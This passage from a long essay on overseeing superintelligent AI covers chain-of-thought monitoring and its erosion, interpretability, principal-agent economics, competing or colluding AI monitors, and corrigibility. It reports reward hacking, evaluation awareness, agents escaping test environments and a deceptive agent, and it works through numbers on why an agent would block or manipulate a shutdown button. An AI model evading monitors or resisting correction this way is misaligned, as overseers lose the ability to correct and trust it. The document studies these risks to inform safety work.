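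They give two reasons why it can work. The first is the design of the transformer, which nearly all leading models use. To produce each piece of text, a transformer passes information up through a fixed number of layers, and results from the upper layers can return to the lower ones only through the text the model has already written. A long series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text, much as most people need paper to multiply two ten-digit numbers. The second reason is that models learn from human writing, so by default they use this text in a way people can read.

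If a model can work through 10 such steps silently and planning a data theft takes 30, some of the plan must appear in writing. If a later model can manage 40, none of it has to. The monitor would then work only when models write out reasoning they don't need to, which they often do. For example, models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test.

Developers usually reward a model for its final answer and not for the reasoning before it, so training puts less pressure on that reasoning to look innocent. A reader can also recognise a bad intention without understanding the plan. For example, a sentence about hiding a change from the reviewers would alarm her even in the middle of mathematics she couldn't follow. Monitoring the reasoning is therefore more promising for catching a system that intends harm than for checking whether an honest system is right.

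Written reasoning can also show that a test is misleading. In a November study by OpenAI, six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a range of 4.6% to 23.5% in the real coding sessions OpenAI analysed. Good behaviour in that test may therefore be weak evidence of how the models behave elsewhere.

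### How training can spoil the evidence

Korbak and colleagues describe several ways in which training could make written reasoning less informative:

- If developers reward only results, the text may drift away from ordinary English, because nothing rewards the model for being readable.
- If they reward reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning whatever it is actually doing.
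- If they reward final answers that look good, the effect may spread to the reasoning, because the same network writes both.
- If they use a monitor to find and fix problems over many training runs, they may end up keeping the kinds of misbehaviour it misses.

Some of this can happen by accident. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists cases in which the reasoning unintentionally influenced the grading, and adds that rewards that don't match what developers want can also make reasoning harder to monitor.

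A different architecture could remove the need for a model to write out its reasoning. A looped transformer sends information through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more steps before producing any text. Reports that GPT-6 Astra used this design alarmed several safety experts, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026). They worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

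Even readable reasoning can omit what influenced a model's answer. In 2025 Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, Exame reports. These figures may exaggerate the problem. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps even when the model doesn't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

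### Measurements from 2026

In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described it as good that models had difficulty shaping their reasoning on request. By September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, according to the OpenAI summary that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

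At OpenAI, Pachocki and colleagues investigated the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Models did better without written reasoning if they were better at predicting text or had certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their writing. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models independently before release, also found in December that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

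Showing a monitor more of a model's reasoning doesn't always help either. In a simulated security test, AISI asked GPT-6.2 Astra to find violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's work. It missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. Exame notes that OpenAI's report doesn't give the number of records or explain why detection got worse. The two models may share blind spots because they belong to the same family, and OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models. The reasoning may also have given the monitor plausible excuses for the violations.

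The trend may be reversible. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that carries as much information as possible about its output. This restored most or all of the lost monitorability in three models with damaged reasoning, and it helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour in undamaged models. A model could in principle meet the same objective by reasoning in a private code that predicts its output, so developers would still have to check that people could read the text.

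*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures the two parts of that check, legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether it includes the steps needed to reach the answer). Poor coverage is a form of opacity, while poor legibility could be a sign of incomprehensibility. The paper suggests that an AI monitor might understand reasoning that people can't, but the overseer would then be trusting the monitor's account.

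### Reading the network itself

If models stop writing down the important parts of their reasoning, people will have to look for them in the models' internal activity. Interpretability, the study of this activity, has succeeded in finding individual concepts. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, could accurately predict many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, even though the system had never seen a human game. So at least some of the concepts inside a superhuman system are familiar to people.

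Researchers can also trace how a few concepts combine. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an internal representation of Texas leading to the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with one for California, the model answered Sacramento. They also studied how the model added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. This explanation was clear but didn't match the computation inside the network.

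Researchers can still explain only very small decisions in detail. Later in 2025, a long paper by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic explained how the same model decides when to start a new line in text of a fixed width, a choice any typist makes without thinking. The model keeps track of the characters since the last line break, compares them with the width of the line, and estimates whether the next word will fit.

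Anthropic said in 2025 that a person needed several hours to understand how its model processed a prompt of a few dozen words, and that even then the method captured only a fraction of the computation. At three hours for every 50 words, a 50,000-word record of an agent's work would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half for one person working full time. AI systems could do much of this analysis, but somebody would have to check them.

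Another problem besides speed, Rost points out, is that current methods extract individual features of a model's activity but don't explain its decisions. Suppose an overseer learns that the concepts of cost, flooding and public anger were all active when a system recommended a site for a power station. She still doesn't know how the system weighed them, or whether it rejected a safer site. Knowing which concepts are active is more useful for spotting possible trouble. If the concept of deception is active while a system writes a safety report, she has a reason to investigate, though the concept might be active because the report discusses fraud.

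### Eliciting latent knowledge

Developers could also train a system to report what it knows. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described the main obstacle with the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show and operates the locks and alarms. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. People watching the camera feed would see nothing wrong, but the system might know the diamond was gone, because it had predicted each step of the theft.

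To extract this knowledge, developers add a reporter, a part of the network that answers the question "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on recordings that people have labelled. The reporter could learn to be a direct translator, which answers from the system's knowledge, or a human simulator, which answers with what a person watching the camera would believe.

| What happened | Camera shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
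|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| Ordinary theft | empty stand | no | no | no |
| Theft with a fake picture | diamond | yes | no | yes |

The reporters differ only in the last case, the one where people need help. If the training data contains no such thefts, both get perfect scores. If it contains some that nobody noticed, their labels are wrong and the human simulator scores higher. With ten unnoticed thefts in 10,000 recordings, the human simulator scores 100% and the direct translator 99.9%. This is the same problem as a student model learning to predict its human raters' mistakes, except that here the system may already have the right answer.

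Developers could try to favour the simpler reporter, hoping that reading out an answer is simpler than modelling a person. Christiano and his co-authors found that this might fail if the system's concepts were very different from human ones, because translating them into human terms could be more complicated than modelling a person. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case and offered prizes for ideas. They received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32, but none solved the problem.

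Later work has mostly looked for methods that succeed in ordinary cases. In 2022 Collin Burns, who went on to lead OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, and his colleagues searched language models for an internal signal that behaves like truth. If the signal gives a statement a probability of 0.9, it should give the opposite statement 0.1. The search uses no human labels, so it doesn't reward a reporter for copying human mistakes. *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero* mentions Burns's argument that such methods should scale to superhuman systems, and connects it with the search for new chess concepts.

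But false beliefs can be consistent in this way too. A guard who wrongly believes the diamond is there also denies that it has gone. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that when a text included a character's opinion, the method could find that opinion instead of the truth.

Alex Mallen and colleagues had more success in the same year, using some labels. They trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. A probe trained on Alice's prompts could often extract the right answer from the model's activity even when the model was giving Bob's wrong one. The probe recovered 89% of the gap between the Alice and Bob prompts on a standard measure of how well it separated true from false, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on.

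This shows that a model can contain a correct answer that its output contradicts, and that people can sometimes extract it. But the experiments used questions whose answers people already knew and could express in familiar concepts. A superintelligence might represent the vault in concepts that don't correspond neatly to "the diamond is still there", and people would have no labelled examples of thefts that had fooled everyone.

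## How people already control agents who know more

People often delegate a task to someone who knows more about it than they do. Patients rely on surgeons, shareholders on chief executives, and governments on central bankers. Economists call the party that delegates the principal and the party that carries out the task the agent. Principals usually manage agents without following everything they do, so the same methods might also work on a more capable AI system.

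### What it costs not to see

Suppose a shop makes £500,000 in a good year and nothing in a bad one. If the manager works hard, the chance of a good year is 80%. If she coasts, it is 40%. She would want £20,000 on top of her salary to make up for the extra effort. An owner who could see how hard she worked would simply pay her that. This owner sees only the results, so he offers a bonus, b, for a good year. She will work hard if

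0.8b − 20,000 ≥ 0.4b

The smallest bonus that satisfies this is £50,000. She earns it in 80% of years, so it averages £40,000 a year, which is £20,000 more than the effort costs her. This £20,000 is an agency rent, the amount an agent gains because the principal can't see what she knows or does. The owner still does well, because the agent's hard work adds £200,000 to an average year.

The rent grows as results become a poorer guide to effort:

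| Chance of a good year if she coasts | Bonus needed | Average cost of the bonus | Rent | Average value of hard work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | £50,000 | £40,000 | £20,000 | £200,000 |
| 60% | £100,000 | £80,000 | £60,000 | £100,000 |
| 70% | £200,000 | £160,000 | £140,000 | £50,000 |

In the last row, the owner is better off letting her slack. Hard work would have produced £50,000 for £20,000 worth of effort, so £30,000 is lost. Economists call this a residual loss. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Jensen and Meckling introduced the term in 1976 for what the principal still loses after paying for monitoring and after the agent has paid for guarantees of good behaviour.

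### What each lever requires

Principals have several ways to reduce these losses, and each requires them to know something:

| Lever | Example | What the principal needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | visiting the shop | what good work looks like |
| Incentives | a bonus for a good year | whether the year was really good, and what the agent wants |
| Competition | interviewing several managers | which of them would do better |
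| Limited mandate | a cap on spending | which decisions are dangerous, and whether the agent keeps to the cap |
| Dismissal | hiring a new manager | when the agent has failed, and who would be an improvement |

Monitoring can remove the problem completely. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) considers customers who pay for an AI service without knowing which model the provider runs. If they can afford an inspection that reveals the model, the provider's rent falls to zero. Similarly, a £5,000 inspection that showed how hard the manager worked would save the shop's owner £15,000 a year. Competition can also remove the rent. If many equally good managers wanted the job, the owner could cut the basic salary by £20,000 and still fill the job, provided the managers could afford the bad years.

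Incentives are harder to apply to AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that incentive pay doesn't work on an AI agent, which leaves monitoring and built-in constraints. More generally, *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) states that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's behaviour can respond to it. A system that could use extra computing power might work for that instead of money. But principals would still have to specify what they wanted in return, and no contract covers every circumstance. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the economics of such incomplete contracts can help us think about alignment.

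Principals who lack the necessary knowledge usually get it from other experts. Company boards hire auditors, patients ask for second opinions, and legislators employ economists. This works when the expert is about as capable as the agent and has different interests. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, which gave the auditor a reason to keep the managers happy. Enron collapsed the following year, after its managers had hidden large debts. No human expert would be as capable as a superintelligence, so its overseers would have to get their knowledge from other AI systems.

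### Hanson and his critics

In 2019 Paul Christiano described a gradual catastrophe in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profits, and some of them seek influence, until people lose control. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this didn't fit the large literature on principals and agents. Economists have found that delegation gets harder when actions are hidden, results are noisy, agents have few substitutes or agents can easily coordinate, but they haven't found that it gets harder when agents are smarter. Most of their models already assume perfectly rational agents, and the agents' rents (what they gain beyond their next-best option) are typically modest.

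Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs people to run the kingdom. He suspected that the child would be better off with more capable agents to choose from. He thought anyone who expected AI to be radically different should have to explain why.

The shop example shows why rationality in these models is not the same as superintelligence. The manager already makes the better choice between working and coasting, so making her cleverer changes nothing. But suppose she discovers that, for £10,000 worth of trouble, she can falsify the accounts so that any year looks good. With a £50,000 bonus, she gains £40,000 by faking and only £20,000 by working. The owner designed the contract for only the first two options, and raising the bonus doesn't fix it, because b − 10,000 is always more than 0.8b − 20,000.

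Carlier and Davidson make a similar criticism in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). The vast majority of models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, so these models can't show how likely a disastrous surprise is. Carlier and Davidson cite Russell's example of a machine that is asked to make the oceans less acidic and uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. After a long search and conversations with several specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) still gives the principal the advantage, because the principal knows how the environment really works and the agent may be mistaken about it.

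Hanson answered that people could make the same complaint about any theory, since all theories rest on assumptions. He added that real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, so critics should build models that include this unawareness. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) also makes an optimistic case for the economic approach, arguing that an AI system that secretly pursues its own goals presents a familiar combination of hidden information and conflicting interests.

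Carlier and Davidson report Christiano's reply that his scenario needs only ordinary agency rents. In that scenario, the main harm comes later, when AI systems use what they have accumulated. Suppose they gained control of 2% of people's wealth each year and never spent any. If total wealth grew by 5% a year, people would be about 2.7 times as rich after 35 years but would own slightly less than half of everything. Principal-agent models measure how much the agent gains, not what it later does with those gains. Carlier and Davidson point out that if an agent spends her wages on a gun and shoots the principal, the shooting doesn't count as an agency rent.

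In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong objected to the example of the child monarch. He cited Edward V of England, whose protector deposed him and became Richard III. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists mostly study places where courts or rivals punish betrayal, so their results don't apply to agents that can escape punishment. A commenter replied that Armstrong had picked out the failures, and that it would be more useful to compare how often advisers depose child rulers and adult rulers.

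That comparison would help show whether a wider gap makes betrayal more common. Armstrong's examples still show that modest rents depend on enforcement. Carlier and Davidson accept that the law might not be able to restrain powerful AI systems, but they expect people to stop using AI if they can't enforce contracts with it. For that to work, people would have to notice the problem while they could still stop. Hanson's argument is therefore most reassuring about AI systems that courts can restrain and whose options people broadly understand.

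### Six tests of authority

Governments delegate to unelected bodies as well as to employees. Rost takes six conditions that people expect such bodies to meet, applies each to an existing institution, and then applies all six to a superintelligence with limited public authority. It might, for example, check whether countries were complying with a treaty. People could override or dissolve it, and would have to renew its mandate regularly. Rost also assumes that the superintelligence is trying to do its job.

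| Test | Question | Existing case | Result for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess its reasons? | COMPAS | structural failure |
| Accountability | Can people make it answer for its actions? | central banks | depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Will it accept correction and shutdown, even if it could resist? | Roman dictators | depends on technical progress |
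| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its decisions? | European Commission | structural failure |
| Subsidiarity | Does it take only the decisions that lower levels can't handle? | national parliaments' checks on EU laws | structural failure |
| Resilience | Can the wider system cope if it fails? | financial regulation after 2008 | structural failure |

A structural failure comes from the capability gap or the basic arrangement, so it would occur however developers built the system. Rost thinks better institutions might fix the failures of subsidiarity and resilience. Fixing those of legitimacy and non-domination would require new political theory, because existing theories assume citizens can roughly follow the reasoning of those who govern them.

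### Why central banks stay accountable

Governments let central banks set interest rates because elected politicians are tempted to boost the economy in the short term. The banks remain accountable because they publish minutes and hold press conferences, their leaders must explain their decisions to the legislature, and politicians can appoint someone else to lead them.

All three work because outsiders can judge the results. When UK inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, nobody needed to understand the Bank of England's models to see that the Bank had missed its 2% target. It was harder to tell how much of this was the Bank's fault and how much was due to energy prices, but Parliament could ask other economists. The checks also work separately, so a strong one can make up for a weak one. If a central bank's minutes are vague, legislators can question its governor, and if the governor's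 answers are poor, the government can appoint someone else next time.

Rost argues that a superintelligence would weaken all three checks at once. Published reasoning and testimony wouldn't help overseers who couldn't follow them. Overseers might see that something had gone wrong but need the system's own analysis to find out why. The system could also predict which measures they would use to judge it and influence those measures. A threat to replace it would do little to deter it, because overseers wouldn't know when to carry out the threat, and the system might be able to avoid the penalty anyway.

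Adding committees and reports does little good unless somebody involved can judge the results. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of three checks catches 70% of serious failures when overseers can judge the results and none when they can't, and that the checks otherwise work independently. If overseers can judge 95% of cases, about 8% of failures get past all three checks. If they can judge only half, about 51% do, and a fourth check would barely reduce this.

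Rost, who runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, presents a conceptual analysis with no measurements. Rost calls a capability gap "radical" when it disables safeguards that work across smaller gaps, so part of the paper's conclusion, that those safeguards fail when the gap is radical, is true by definition. The paper doesn't establish which tasks would have such a gap. For example, inflation would remain easy to measure whoever set interest rates, though the long-term effects of a policy might not be.

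The standard is also demanding. An authority that fails any one of the six tests is inadequate, and Rost admits that existing institutions don't pass them all perfectly. He classes accountability as a problem that depends on technical progress, but concedes that this may understate how seriously the three checks fail together. His analysis covers only one system, and he accepts that several systems checking one another might do better, especially on resilience and non-domination.

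### Competition between AI systems

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, show how several misaligned systems could serve a user almost as well as one aligned system. In one of their examples, a doctor takes advice from AI systems that drug companies have built. Each system values the patient's health but also favours its own company's drug. Suppose the bias is worth six points:

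| | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the patient | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Value to company A's system | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Value to company B's system | 6 | 15 | 5 |
| Value to company C's system | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| Average of the three systems | 8 | 11 | 7 |

The biases cancel out in the average, which ranks the drugs by their benefit to the patient. The doctor doesn't have to calculate this average. If she uses company A's system and prescribes drug A, companies B and C would both prefer her to prescribe drug B. Either could win her business by offering honest advice, so the bad arrangement can't last.

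Collina and colleagues prove a general version for a user who tests every system and then picks the best. If a weighted average of the systems' goals differs from her own by at most ε, any stable outcome gives her a result within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned system would give her.

Further tests used 100 simulated AI personas to check whether suitable averages exist. The best weighted average had about 52% less error than the best single persona on ethical judgements and more than 70% less on film ratings. A simple average was worse than the best persona on the film ratings. These tests show that useful averages can exist, but not that real systems would compete as the theory predicts.

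Competition can't cancel a bias that all the systems share. If all three favoured drug A by six points, it would score 12 on average and drug B only 9. One bias that AI systems might share is an interest in staying switched on. The theory also assumes that the doctor can work out which system serves her patients best. If the capability gap is too wide for that, she could choose the most convincing system regardless of how good its advice is.

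Competition might also stop helping people once AI systems no longer needed them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models bargaining between people and AI that doesn't care about them. Let θ be the fraction of its full productivity that the AI keeps without human help. Let γ be the cost people could impose on it if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the most it could produce, and let x be the share of resources people need to be as well off as before AI. Bargaining can leave them better off only if

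x < 1 − θ + γ

Suppose people need 10% of resources and can't harm the AI. If θ is 0.7, the AI could gain by giving them up to 30% in return for their help. If θ is 0.95, it would give them at most 5%, less than they need. Competition between AI systems for human partners could raise people's share, but not above 1 − θ. Mohseni assumes, but doesn't prove, that θ will rise as AI becomes more capable. He also accepts that AI might leave people alone if it wanted nothing they had.

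He also considers what happens when AI systems monitor one another. In one example, aligned systems leave 20% of their resources to people, while misaligned ones keep everything, so they spread faster. Monitors that catch a misaligned system take half of its resources. They would catch 80% of misaligned systems if every monitor were aligned, but the rate falls as more of the monitors are misaligned. Misaligned systems die out if they start below half of the population and take over if they start above half. If monitors would catch only 50% even with every monitor aligned, that threshold drops to 20%. Monitors might also collude, which would make them even less reliable.

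Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they monitor. That would be difficult if only the newest AI systems could understand one another's work.

### Narrow mandates and the right to refuse

If people can't judge a superintelligence in general, they might give it authority only where they can judge the results. Rost also suggests this, and it resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's case for limiting what AI can access. Keeping the mandate narrow is difficult. A legislature that sees the system doing well might keep giving it more jobs. In a crisis, the system might go beyond its mandate, and people might approve this afterwards because it worked. Many problems also cross boundaries, so a system in charge of energy has reasons to advise on transport and housing. Each expansion could be reasonable, but together they could leave people with little to decide.

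Formal limits don't always have much force, even between human institutions. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected that a proposed EU law on strikes and other collective action went beyond what the EU should decide. The rules allowed the European Commission to continue anyway. It withdrew the proposal, but said it did so for lack of political support, not because the parliaments were right. Rost thinks independent courts with the power to enforce a mandate could do better, though their judges would have to recognize when the system had exceeded it.

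Another reply is that authority doesn't have to follow ability. A surgeon may know far more than her patient, but the patient can still refuse the operation. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls it a fallacy to infer that an expert should be the boss. Gholinejad makes a similar argument about software: people should keep the final say however capable their AI agents become. In his proposal, people approve the relatively few decisions and agreements that guide a project, and automatic checks compare every change with those.

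This would save reviewers a lot of reading, but the decisions they kept might be the hardest to judge. Gaube and colleagues point out that an overseer can intervene effectively only if she understands when to act and has the power to do so. A right of refusal gives her some of that power but doesn't help her understand when to use it. If she approves recommendations she can't judge, the system is in effect making the decisions.

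She also needs the system to respect her refusal. Mohseni argues that when people can no longer enforce a law themselves, they depend on the values of whoever enforces it, which might be another AI system. Rome gave its dictators emergency powers for up to six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and then resigned. Rost notes that Cincinnatus lived among people who expected him to give up power and could have punished him for refusing. If a superintelligence faced no such pressure, people's authority over it would depend on its willingness to accept correction.

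## Relying on the system's motives

People could try to build a superintelligence that has no motive to harm them or escape correction, instead of trying to outthink it. A system's motives here are the outcomes its choices tend to bring about, whether or not it feels anything.

### The mother and the baby

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton said that trying to keep AI submissive was "not going to work", because systems much smarter than people would find ways around any restraint. He wanted developers to give these systems something like maternal instincts. Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent AI* quotes his reason, which was that the only model of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby". A baby can't check its mother's decisions or punish her, but her instincts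 make its crying hard to ignore.

Hinton's proposal to give AI motherly instincts gives up the power of dismissal, one of the main ways principals control agents. According to *Geoffrey Hinton Warns AI Developers To Give The Technology "Motherly Instincts"*, Hinton said that "an assistant is someone you can fire" but that "you can't fire your mother, thankfully."

Hinton expects the maternal instinct to last, because most AI mothers wouldn't want to remove it and let people die. A capable system's tendency to protect its goals from change is usually a worry, but here it would help people. However, a system that cared about people in a slightly wrong way would protect that motive too.

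In a later talk in Toronto, Hinton said that AI should care more about people than about itself, and that only such systems could protect people from rogue ones. BetaKit reports that he called the idea "the best I can do here, so far". In August 2026, after AI agents had broken out of their test environments, he added that developers might manage to make AI care this way "because we're still in control", according to Egan's *Godfather of AI*. The remark implies that they would have to do so before losing control.

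The comparison does little to show how to produce such a motive. Mothers who ignored their babies left fewer descendants, so over an enormous number of generations natural selection favoured care. It acted on whether babies survived, and each failure harmed only one family. Developers have much less time, and one failure in a superintelligence could harm everyone. They would also reward behaviour that looks caring to the people who judge it, which a system could produce without caring. Hinton admits he doesn't know how to build the instinct.

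Mothers also overrule their babies. A mother will hold a screaming baby still for a vaccination, so the baby influences her without controlling her. Most children eventually take over their own decisions, but people might never catch up with a superintelligence. Since mothers tend to put their own children first, a maternal system might also favour whichever people it treated as its own.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objects to this loss of authority. She told CNN that Hinton's view was "the wrong way to frame it" and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection is about what people should be willing to accept, and those who agree with her still need a way to keep that agency when the system is far more capable than they are.

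LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun would build systems that can act only to achieve the goals people give them, within hardwired guardrails. These range from broad ones, such as empathy and subservience to humans, to specific ones, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. Engineers can define and test the knife rule, but nobody has an exact definition of empathy, so a system would probably have to learn it from human judgements, including mistaken ones.

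Ben Goertzel, who runs the AI company SingularityNET, thinks that developers can bring AI up well. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, he accepts that a mind chosen at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people, but argues that nobody will choose one at random, because developers decide how the system works, who controls it and what it does early on. This is a good answer to arguments based on the number of possible minds. He also claims that intelligence and compassion tend to go together, since mammals are more caring than reptiles and humans extend compassion more widely than other mammals do. But these examples are a small sample from a single evolutionary history, and humans kill billions of farm animals a year. Goertzel says that nothing can guarantee a good outcome.

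He told CNN that the agents behind the 2026 breakouts were amoral, not evil, and "didn't know they're cheating". This is harder to believe of the Claude agent that invented a user to win over a software maintainer, because it behaved as though it expected the maintainer to object.

### Why an agent might resist shutdown

Developers are unlikely to get a system's motives exactly right, so they would want to be able to correct it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) say that a corrigible system must at least let people change it or turn it off, avoid deceiving or manipulating them, repair or report broken safeguards, and make sure that any system it builds is corrigible too.

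They consider an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility, a number that measures how well the likely outcomes meet its goal. Suppose that finishing a project is worth 100 to the agent, and that there is a 40% chance people will press its shutdown button first. At a cost of 5, it can block the button or trick people into pressing it. Developers can also give it a reward for shutting down when somebody presses the button. The expected utilities are:

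| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block it | Trick people into pressing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 95 | −5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| 150 | 120 | 95 | 145 |

With no reward for shutdown, the agent does best by blocking the button. With a reward of 150, it does best by getting itself shut down, perhaps by doing something alarming. It leaves the button alone only if the reward is between 87.5 and about 108. If interfering reduces its payoff by 1 instead of 5, that range shrinks to between 97.5 and about 102. A more capable agent would presumably lose less by interfering, so developers would need to set the reward more precisely for the systems they most needed to correct.

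The right reward also changes over time. If good news doubles the project's value to 200 while the reward stays at 100, the agent expects 160 from leaving the button alone and 195 from blocking it.

Soares and colleagues also tried a variation on utility indifference, a method Stuart Armstrong had proposed. Their version keeps adjusting the reward so that the agent always expects as much from a shutdown as from carrying on. The agent would then have no incentive to block the button, but it also wouldn't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make sure that machinery it built obeyed a shutdown command. Armstrong's version avoids this flaw, but it gives the agent a reason to act as if it had false beliefs, for example by taking bad gambles.

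An agent built to the variation could also have a reason to press the button itself. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent's expected utility without a shutdown is 10. The reward for a shutdown rises to match, so building the arm seems twice as good as watching.

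Soares and colleagues found no formula that met all their requirements. They also doubted that penalties for deception would help, because the agent would still have a reason to look for deceptions that the penalty didn't cover.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes making shutdown the system's goal, so that if it escaped people's control it would turn itself off instead of doing harm. Soares and colleagues had warned that such a system might manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein thinks this problem is manageable, and a system that can reach its own off button has no need to manipulate anyone. But developers who wanted any work from it would presumably have to keep the button out of reach until it finished, which would give it a reason to manipulate them.

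All these calculations assume an agent that consistently maximises expected utility. Today's language models are less consistent, so the calculations don't show how often a real system would resist. They do show an incentive to resist, which may become stronger as developers train systems for long projects.

### A robot that is unsure what people want

Russell's answer is to build a system that tries to do what people want but is uncertain what that is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which he co-wrote, shows how this could give a robot a reason to keep its off switch. The robot aims only to benefit a woman and has a plan that affects her. It can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off, or show her the plan and let her decide whether to switch the robot off.

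Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth 100 to her and a 40% chance that it would cost her 50. Its options are then worth:

- acting without asking: 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40
- switching itself off: 0
- asking, if she always decides correctly: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60

Asking is worth 20 more than acting, because she stops the plan only when it would harm her. As the robot becomes more confident in its plan, this advantage shrinks, and if she sometimes decides wrongly it can become a disadvantage:

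| Robot's estimate of the chance that the plan is harmful | Gain from asking if she is always right | Gain from asking if she is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | 12 |
| 10% | 5 | −4.5 |
| 1% | 0.5 | −9.5 |
| 0% | 0 | −10 |

A robot that is 90% sure of its plan would therefore rather bypass a person who makes mistakes 10% of the time. Even at 60% confidence, it would bypass her if she were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

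A wider capability gap could make both problems worse. A more capable system would probably learn people's preferences better and have fewer doubts, while people would make more mistakes about its plans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. No sensible designer would let the child switch the car off on the way. If Hinton is right that people will be like babies to a superintelligence, people would be in the toddler's position.

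Bypassing people is dangerous when the system is confident but wrong about what is good for them, though it might do little harm if the system were right. Soares and colleagues imagine a system that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction and is unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would be willing to learn more about the drugs, but it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop the drugging, because it is certain of its goal.

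Developers can't solve this by making a system doubt everything, because such a system would be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that excessive doubt reduces the robot's usefulness more when it has more options. They also assume that the robot can learn about the woman's preferences only from her decision. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

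Later papers extend the analysis. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it has some uncertainty. The table shows that some uncertainty may not be enough.

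### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, wants to build AI that has no goals of its own. He founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop what he calls Scientist AI. Its central component is a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no preference about what happens. Fortune (2026) quotes him as "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals.

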